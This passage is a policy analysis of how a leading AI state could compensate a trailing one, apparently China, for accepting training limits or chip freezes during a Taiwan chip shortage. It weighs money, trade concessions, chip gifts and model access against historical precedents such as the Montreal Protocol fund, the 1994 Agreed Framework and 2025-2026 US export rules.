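Members raised the Multilateral Fund to $200 million in 1991, and it had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries by June 2026, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund's latest budget in UNEP's records is $965 million, including $525.6 million in new contributions. The hypothetical $160 billion for a trailing state in AI is about 35 times everything the fund has allocated.

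China received some of the money for closing factories. In 2013 it agreed to end its production of HCFCs, a later group of refrigerants, and to retire even the capacity it wasn't using (*Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs*, from the trade publication ACHR News). During a shortage of Taiwanese chips, the United States could pay China to leave chip factories idle. A government that expected such an offer would have a reason to build more factories first.

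Besides offering money, the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. In Pfluger's account, China saw the fund as a way to modernise its industry and keep its exports competitive, while India joined more reluctantly, to get money and technology and to avoid sanctions. India insisted on the technology because it feared depending on replacement chemicals that only foreign companies could make. If China were offered goods or services in place of its own chips, its government would probably also fear depending on foreign suppliers.

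There are good reasons to doubt the arrangement would work for AI. Companies had developed affordable substitutes for CFCs, and consumers did not care which chemical their refrigerators used. AI accelerators have no comparable substitute. Under a ceiling on training runs, a trailing state could still use smaller models as a partial substitute for larger ones, but a freeze on chip holdings would leave it with fewer chips than it wanted.

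Rivalry is the more serious obstacle. Chinese refrigerators posed no military threat to the United States, and the donors benefited directly from every tonne of CFCs that China did not release. In an AI agreement, the donor would be strengthening the state it was trying to stay ahead of. Even in 1990, one major prospective contributor warned that the fund should not become a precedent for other negotiations.

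### A schedule under which the leader cuts more

The ozone treaty also made rich countries cut first. Under the 1990 revision, they had to cut CFC use to half its 1986 level by 1995, to 15% by 1997 and to zero by 2000. They had ended nearly all CFC use by 1996, according to a statement carried by CSRwire, while developing countries had until 2010. The Baruch Plan instead required the trailing state to act first.

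A ten-year grace period would be far too long for AI, since the trailing state in Gan's scenario would catch up with a paused leader in 12 months. The leader might tolerate a grace period of a few months, but only if it ended well before the trailing state caught up.

The leading state could instead cut its research budget faster. In the example with 9 million and 1 million H100-equivalents, half of them used for research, the leader starts with 4.5 million for research and the trailing state with 0.5 million. If the leader halved its research budget every year and the trailing state kept its own, the leader would have about 0.56 million after three years, ignoring wear, and the gap in research compute would almost vanish. But the freed chips would go to running finished models, so the lead in deployment would grow to about seventeen to one, as under an equal research budget.

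Only a cut in holdings would avoid that. Suppose that production has stopped in Taiwan, and that the trailing state agrees to stop building and loses 10% of its chips a year to wear. The leading state withdraws enough chips to lose 30% a year in all. After three years:

| | Leading state | Trailing state | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 6.56 million | 1.54 million | 4.3 to 1 |
| Freeze on holdings | 6.56 million | 0.73 million | 9 to 1 |
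| Freeze with a larger cut for the leader | 3.09 million | 0.73 million | 4.2 to 1 |

The larger cut leaves the trailing state in the same relative position as refusing would, so it removes the lock-in, but each state would have less than half the chips it would have without an agreement. The trailing state would also need to know what had happened to the withdrawn chips, because the leader could switch them back on if it had stored them. Destroying them would prevent this, but it would eliminate scarce hardware that nobody could replace.

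The CFC schedule's unequal treatment of countries was also easier to accept because it was temporary. Every country eventually had to reach zero, so nobody had to agree on permanent shares. A full pause on frontier training would also avoid that negotiation, whereas a freeze on holdings would require the two states to choose a ratio to stop at.

### Payments that help the recipient build what the treaty forbids

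The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice, is the most widely available form of the civilian nuclear help promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) asked whether the programme makes states more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They compiled data on the agency's projects in each country from the early 1970s onwards and compared them with governments' decisions to pursue weapons, controlling for other influences. States that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel) were significantly more likely to start a weapons programme.

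The direction of causation is hard to establish because a government already considering a bomb has a strong reason to ask for fuel-cycle projects, and a statistical model can only partly control for that. Hymans (2011) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that international civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper the growth of developing countries' weapons capacities.

Brown and Kaplow's distinction between kinds of help is useful even if the size of the effect is uncertain. Civilian and military work overlap most in the nuclear fuel cycle. For AI, the equivalents are chip-making machines, memory and the software for designing processors. Ordinary chips for cars or lower tariffs on furniture would be much less risky, although any payment frees money for the recipient to spend elsewhere.

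### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States tried to compensate a hostile state for halting its nuclear program. North Korea agreed to freeze its small plutonium reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. In return, it would receive two modern power reactors by 2003 and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. It would also get easier trade and formal assurances that the United States would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against it.

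In return for the payments, North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under international inspection. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded that without the deal it could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Preventing even a fraction of that number would have been a large return on the $403.7 million that the United States spent on energy aid (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

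North Korea could not count on receiving the promised oil and reactors. The US administration had to get the oil money from Congress every year, while the annual cost rose from about $30 million to over $100 million (Congressional Research Service, 2002). In 1998 Congress eliminated the funding after North Korea tested a missile, although the agreement did not cover missiles. The administration then had to reaffirm its commitment to the shipments. Builders did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002, a few months before the year it was originally due to be finished.

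The security assurances were just as fragile. In October 2000 the two governments declared that neither had hostile intent. Fifteen months later President Bush included North Korea in an "axis of evil", and a leaked policy document listed it among possible targets for American nuclear weapons.

North Korea was also an unreliable partner. It restricted inspectors' access to its nuclear waste and began pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, away from the frozen sites. It also wanted separate compensation for access. When American intelligence became suspicious of an underground site at Kumchang-ri, North Korea initially asked for a million tons of grain for one visit, according to NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*. It settled for food aid and better relations, and the inspectors found no reactor.

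The exchange broke down in late 2002. After American officials said they had evidence of the enrichment programme, KEDO, the consortium supplying the oil, suspended shipments. North Korea restarted its reactor, expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO cancelled the new power reactors in 2006.

Payment in instalments worked at the sites inspectors could watch, in line with Gan's model, but did much less to deter cheating elsewhere. Beijing could likewise collect payments for limiting China's declared data centres while training models on smuggled chips at a hidden site.

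Instalments also expose the recipient to the payer's politics. If Beijing expected a later Congress to stop paying, and so valued a promised 0.2 at only half, the response window needed in the example would be more than nine months instead of 8.3. A fund with a jointly run committee, like the one for the ozone layer, would be harder for one legislature to stop, but countries could still fail to pay. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records that speakers were already complaining in 1992 that a great many countries had not paid.

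### Who would pay during a shortage?

The United States negotiated the Agreed Framework, but South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the estimated $4 billion for the reactors, according to GAO (1997), the American government's audit office. These two allies had a strong interest in the outcome because they were North Korea's neighbours. The European Union later contributed 15 to 20 million euros a year.

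Washington might again ask allies to contribute, since they too would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. But a chip shortage would be a bad time to ask, because a stoppage in Taiwan would hurt manufacturers in Japan, South Korea and Europe, and governments would be spending heavily to support their own industries.

The American government would also face claims from domestic companies, because private companies own most of the compute. How much they could reasonably demand depends on the limit. Under a ceiling on training runs, they could keep serving customers at the high prices that a shortage brings, so many would lose little. Under the schedule that halves the lead, they would have about 3.5 million fewer H100-equivalents in service after three years than without it. American law requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, but a rule that only restricts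 how they use it may not count as a taking. If the government had to buy the chips, it would do so when they were most expensive.

The same scarcity would raise the value of chips already in place, and the US government could tax part of that windfall to raise some of the money. A payment of $160 billion would come to about $11,000 for each of the 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025. Owners might be able to afford it, but few American politicians would want to defend taxing the country's largest companies to pay China.

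Trade concessions would be easier to arrange because a president can often lower a tariff or relax an export control without asking Congress for money. The next president can usually reverse these concessions just as easily, so Beijing would have reason to discount them too.

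## Would shared compute or guaranteed access be accepted and believed?

A trailing state that fears losing ground in compute might prefer compute to money or trade concessions. The leading state could hand over chips, contribute to a jointly run pool, rent out remote computing, or guarantee access to finished AI models. Who controls the hardware determines how easily the recipient could lose what it was promised, and whether it could use it to cheat.

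| Offer | Who holds the hardware | Who can cut off access | Could it serve a breakout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of chips | The trailing state | Nobody, though the supplier can withhold repairs and software | Yes |
| Jointly run pool | The host country | The host, or either partner by walking out | Yes, if one partner seizes it or uses what it learned there |
| Remote rental | A cloud company, in the leading state or elsewhere | The company, or a government with power over it | Yes, unless the company checks what its customers run |
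| Guaranteed use of finished models | The leading state's AI companies | Those companies or their government | Only by copying the models |

A transfer of chips is the most secure offer for the recipient and the most dangerous for the leading state, while guaranteed access to models is the least secure and the least dangerous.

### Proposals for sharing AI

Most published proposals for sharing AI are meant for countries with little of their own. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build AI systems and distribute them where private companies do not. Countries might join by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict its military use. In the "Chips for Peace" plan published by LawAI, the United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier AI, coordinate their policies and share the benefits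 of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) says leading states could share the inputs to AI, access to finished systems, or profits, and could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. A believable promise to share might persuade a weaker state not to race, because losing the race would harm it less. But a leading state could also break the promise and leave the recipient more vulnerable than if it had never relied on the help. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, notes that sharing might also appeal to leading states that want more of the world market.

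Dennis and colleagues think a dominant United States might offer competitors limited benefits as reassurance, but they expect this to face greater political and security obstacles than sharing with other countries. Giving chips to a country that has only a few thousand creates little danger of a breakout. The danger is greater with China, which already has over a million chips and whose models are only months behind American ones.

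Some proposals would give a rival much more. Under *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), one multinational body would develop the most advanced AI and distribute the benefits among its members, which would ban such work everywhere else. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. Each country would get its own version of the joint model and roughly half of the compute for running it.

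Goldstein and Salib chose a joint laboratory because they doubt that either country would believe a simple promise to share models. A state could secretly build a better model and share a worse one. If the joint laboratory is the best in the world, both countries know that they have the best model available.

The joint laboratory would need a great many chips to stay the best. To supply half of a pool the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, China would have had to commit nearly half of all the compute in the country. A training limit would make it easier for the laboratory to stay ahead, because its rivals would be forbidden to train at the same scale.

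The equal split of compute would take more from the leading state. If a leading state with 9 million chips and a trailing state with 1 million each used half their chips to run models and split the rest equally, the leader would give up the use of 2 million. During a halt in chip production, those chips would have to come from existing American users.

Countries other than the United States and China might prefer to pool their own resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that these countries must otherwise either adopt foreign AI, whose owners can copy their data or cut them off, or fall behind. The proposed partnership would begin with hardware such as Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, and add five European sites with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. A halt before those chips arrived would leave the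 partnership far short of a frontier project.

### How many chips could the leader give away?

Gan's model suggests that sharing compute on a large scale to save the agreement could instead make it unworkable. With the leader's compute, the trailing state would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring a breakout would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement could never start, because it requires a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, 3.45 months would be enough.

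This comparison also changes whether the trailing state copies the leader. In Gan's main example, copying accounts for 81% of the trailing state's initial progress, while the 4.4-month case has no copying at all. A real recipient of chips would keep copying, and adding copying back to Gan's equations shortens the window to about 3.7 months.

Smaller gifts of compute would reduce the time the agreement is supportable by less. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so doubling the trailing state's chips puts it where it would otherwise have been six months later. The agreement would then be supportable until month 12.9 instead of 18.9.

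The next table applies the same equations to a halt in production, with no growth in compute. One side again starts with 9 million chips and the other with 1 million.

| What the trailing state receives | Lead in chips afterwards | Response window |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 to 1 | 15.1 months |
| 1 million chips | 4 to 1 | 12.6 months |
| 2 million chips | 2.3 to 1 | 11.3 months |
| 4 million chips | None | 9.7 months |
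| Access to models that doubles its rate of copying | 9 to 1 | 10.3 months |

If the leader expects to get 60% of the control in a race, the agreement needs a window of 11.15 months. The agreement could therefore survive a gift of 1 million chips and barely survive one of 2 million.

In the Taiwan shortage, the smaller gift would also make up for most of what the trailing state would lose under a freeze. If it accepted both the freeze and the gift, it would have 1.46 million chips after three years, compared with the 1.54 million it could have by refusing. The leading state would have 5.8 million chips instead of 6.6 million, a lead of four to one. It would lose far less than under the schedule that reaches about the same ratio by having it withdraw chips.

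The windows in the table may be too long. In Gan's model, the trailing state does its own research at only 13% of the leader's speed. Under the square-root rule, a nine-to-one gap in chips alone would leave it at a third of the leader's speed, so the model assumes some further handicap. If Chinese laboratories use their chips as well as American laboratories do, every window would be shorter.

A gift could also give the trailing state a reason to race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology encourages a weaker state to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. In Gan's model, a large enough gift could have this effect on a state too weak to find racing worthwhile.

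Delivering the chips in instalments would discourage cheating, as with money, but the recipient would worry about the chips still to come.

### Models instead of chips

The leading state could promise to run its finished models for the trailing state instead of handing over hardware. According to Dennis and colleagues, the American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their main AI services as of January 2025, so a guarantee would be a real concession.

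Guaranteed access would be worth much less to China than chips. The provider could see what its customers asked, so the Chinese armed forces could hardly use the service for anything secret. Civilian users could lose it overnight if the two governments quarreled.

Access to models could also harm the leader. If it doubled the trailing state's rate of copying, it would shorten the response window more than a gift of 2 million chips would, as the table shows. The doubling is an assumption, and providers could reduce copying by limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious ones. But they would have to enforce those limits on a customer that had been promised access by their own government.

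The leader could instead hand over a model's weights. This would use up no scarce hardware, and nobody could switch the model off once the recipient ran it on its own chips. It would also close the gap in existing models. Gan finds that when countries have equally good models, a breakout immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so whether an agreement can be supported depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, then at the baseline cost no agreement can start. If it takes 12 months, an agreement can be supported for 12.4 months while compute keeps growing, and potentially for as long as a halt lasts.

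### What happened to the H200

The clearest test of an American offer of compute is the sale of Nvidia's H200, a chip that matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has more and faster memory. The United States had barred its export to China. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it.

The formal terms followed on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which administers American export controls, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that:

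- shipments of the product to China would not exceed half of those to American customers
- no American order would suffer a delay
- the sale would not divert factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users
- the buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely

A laboratory in the United States also had to test samples before export, and the exporter had to pay a 25% tariff to bring the chips into the country on their way to China.

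These terms would fail in a shortage. If production stopped, almost any H200 sent to China would be one that an American customer was waiting for, so exporters could not truthfully make the required promises. Washington would have to write new rules to offer chips during a halt. The law lets the bureau issue such rules without advance notice or public comment, so they could be adopted quickly, but they could be withdrawn just as quickly.

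By May the US government had approved sales of Nvidia H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. The first significant deliveries came in August, when the Chinese government was issuing its own import licences case by case. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

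By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. That is equal to about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended in October. That figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it would mean a price of only $4,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted many of them as sold, or the sources may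 have overstated the number.

Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow. The reluctance came from the Chinese government, which would be the one to sign a training limit.

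Beijing's choices suggest that it would accept access to foreign chips more readily for training than for inference. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. If the supply ends, a company still has the models it trained on foreign chips, but a service that runs on those chips depends on them every day. Under a training limit, the United States would probably offer the reverse, allowing access for inference but not for training.

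Protecting Huawei's sales could also explain Beijing's preference. That motive would be weaker in a shortage, when Huawei could sell everything it made. China might then accept chips that it turned away in 2026, particularly if it could keep them in the country.

### Renting after November 2026

*Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) reports that the US government moved in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, largely because of the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with missing chips.

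The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100-equivalents. ByteDance's cluster of over 2,000 B200s in Norway is well above it. Chinese companies rented about a million H100-equivalents in total, but the rule counts each data centre or linked group separately.

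Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm also says the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. A Chinese customer could therefore lose a service it had thought was lawful and be told that the service had always been unlawful.

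The rule's timing also matters for a government weighing an American promise. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China.

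Washington had never promised China this access, so the rule did not break an agreement. American officials could reasonably say they were closing a loophole. The bureau had already said in guidance in May that sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China needed a licence, a requirement dating from 2023 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Even so, the episode shows how quickly the United States can act against compute that China uses but does not hold.

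In a complete halt, the same threat would be weaker abroad. The owner of a Malaysian data centre obeys Washington partly because it wants to buy more American chips. If nobody were making chips, it would lose less by keeping its Chinese customers. Washington could still withhold software or impose financial sanctions, but China might be able to rent compute more safely in third countries than in the United States.

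Customers can use rented compute to break the training limits unless someone monitors what they run. A cluster just under the new threshold would need about 39 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

Friendly governments have seen American terms change too. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany and Britain, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Israel, each faced a cap of roughly 50,000 chips through 2027. They could get more through agreements with Washington, and cloud companies could exceed the caps by meeting security standards. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could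 expect to be refused.

The framework was close to a standing offer of compute in return for accepting rules, but it lasted four months. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework and would replace it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The remote-access rule formally repealed most of the framework eighteen months later.

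The withdrawal made chips easier for most countries to buy. But it also weakened the idea of trading compliance for access, because a government that had accepted strict security terms would have seen its neighbours get chips without accepting those terms. The rule of November 2026 then added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. None of these countries is an American rival, so Beijing would have little reason to expect more stable treatment.

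### Making the promise harder to break

Nuclear power offers a model of insurance against a cut-off. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has owned a bank of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large power reactor. A member state can buy from the bank if politics has interrupted the state's normal supply, it cannot get fuel elsewhere and its nuclear material is under full inspection. States do not have to give up enriching their own uranium to qualify, as several developing countries had feared they would.

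An international body could similarly own a reserve of accelerators, which a trailing state could draw on if the leader broke its promise. But donors set up the uranium bank for about $150 million, and a useful compute reserve would cost far more. A million H200s would cost about 750 billion yuan, or more than $100 billion, at the unofficial Chinese price of October 2026. The uranium bank can be small because few countries are likely to need it at once, whereas a compute reserve would have to cover nearly everything promised to one very large customer.

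The reserve would have chips during a halt only if someone stocked it beforehand or took chips out of existing data centres. Leaving scarce chips idle would be wasteful, so the body could run them in a third country for the trailing state from the start, and cut that state off only for a proven breach. The host country could still seize the chips. Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia, so Washington would probably want a different host.

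To protect the trailing state's access, the leading state could deposit money with a neutral institution and forfeit it if it ended that access without good cause. The two governments would need an arbitrator, since the leader could always claim that the other side had cheated. Money is also a poor substitute for compute when there are no chips to buy. The deposit would become a weaker deterrent during a long shortage, because the leader would gain more each year by taking the compute back. A deposit of working chips would remain a deterrent because the chips would also become more valuable.

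China could also retaliate by withholding minerals. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on rare-earth exports, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The H200 decision came a few weeks later, but Nvidia had also lobbied for it, so it is impossible to say how much the minerals mattered. The threat would still work in a halt, because rare earths go into cars, aircraft and weapons as well as electronics. But stockpiles would delay the harm, whereas a provider can end remote access in minutes. New mines and refineries outside China would gradually weaken the threat.

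When no replacements exist, the trailing state's best protection against a cut-off is hardware on its own soil, but location alone isn't enough. Leicht argues in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that data centres sold abroad as "sovereign" often leave the buyer dependent on the American supplier. To be secure, the trailing state would need spare parts, software it could maintain itself, and proof that nobody could disable the chips remotely.

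The leader would in turn want assurance that the recipient could not use the chips for a secret training run. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes chips with built-in mechanisms that could limit the size of a run. Nobody can build these into a finished chip, so during a halt the two states would have to rely on external devices and inspectors. The state holding the chips could eventually remove the devices. The leader would therefore do better to choose a number of chips whose misuse it could tolerate. On Gan's figures, a million chips would leave a window of 12.6 months even if the trailing state used them all for a breakout, but that is only six weeks longer than the agreement needs.
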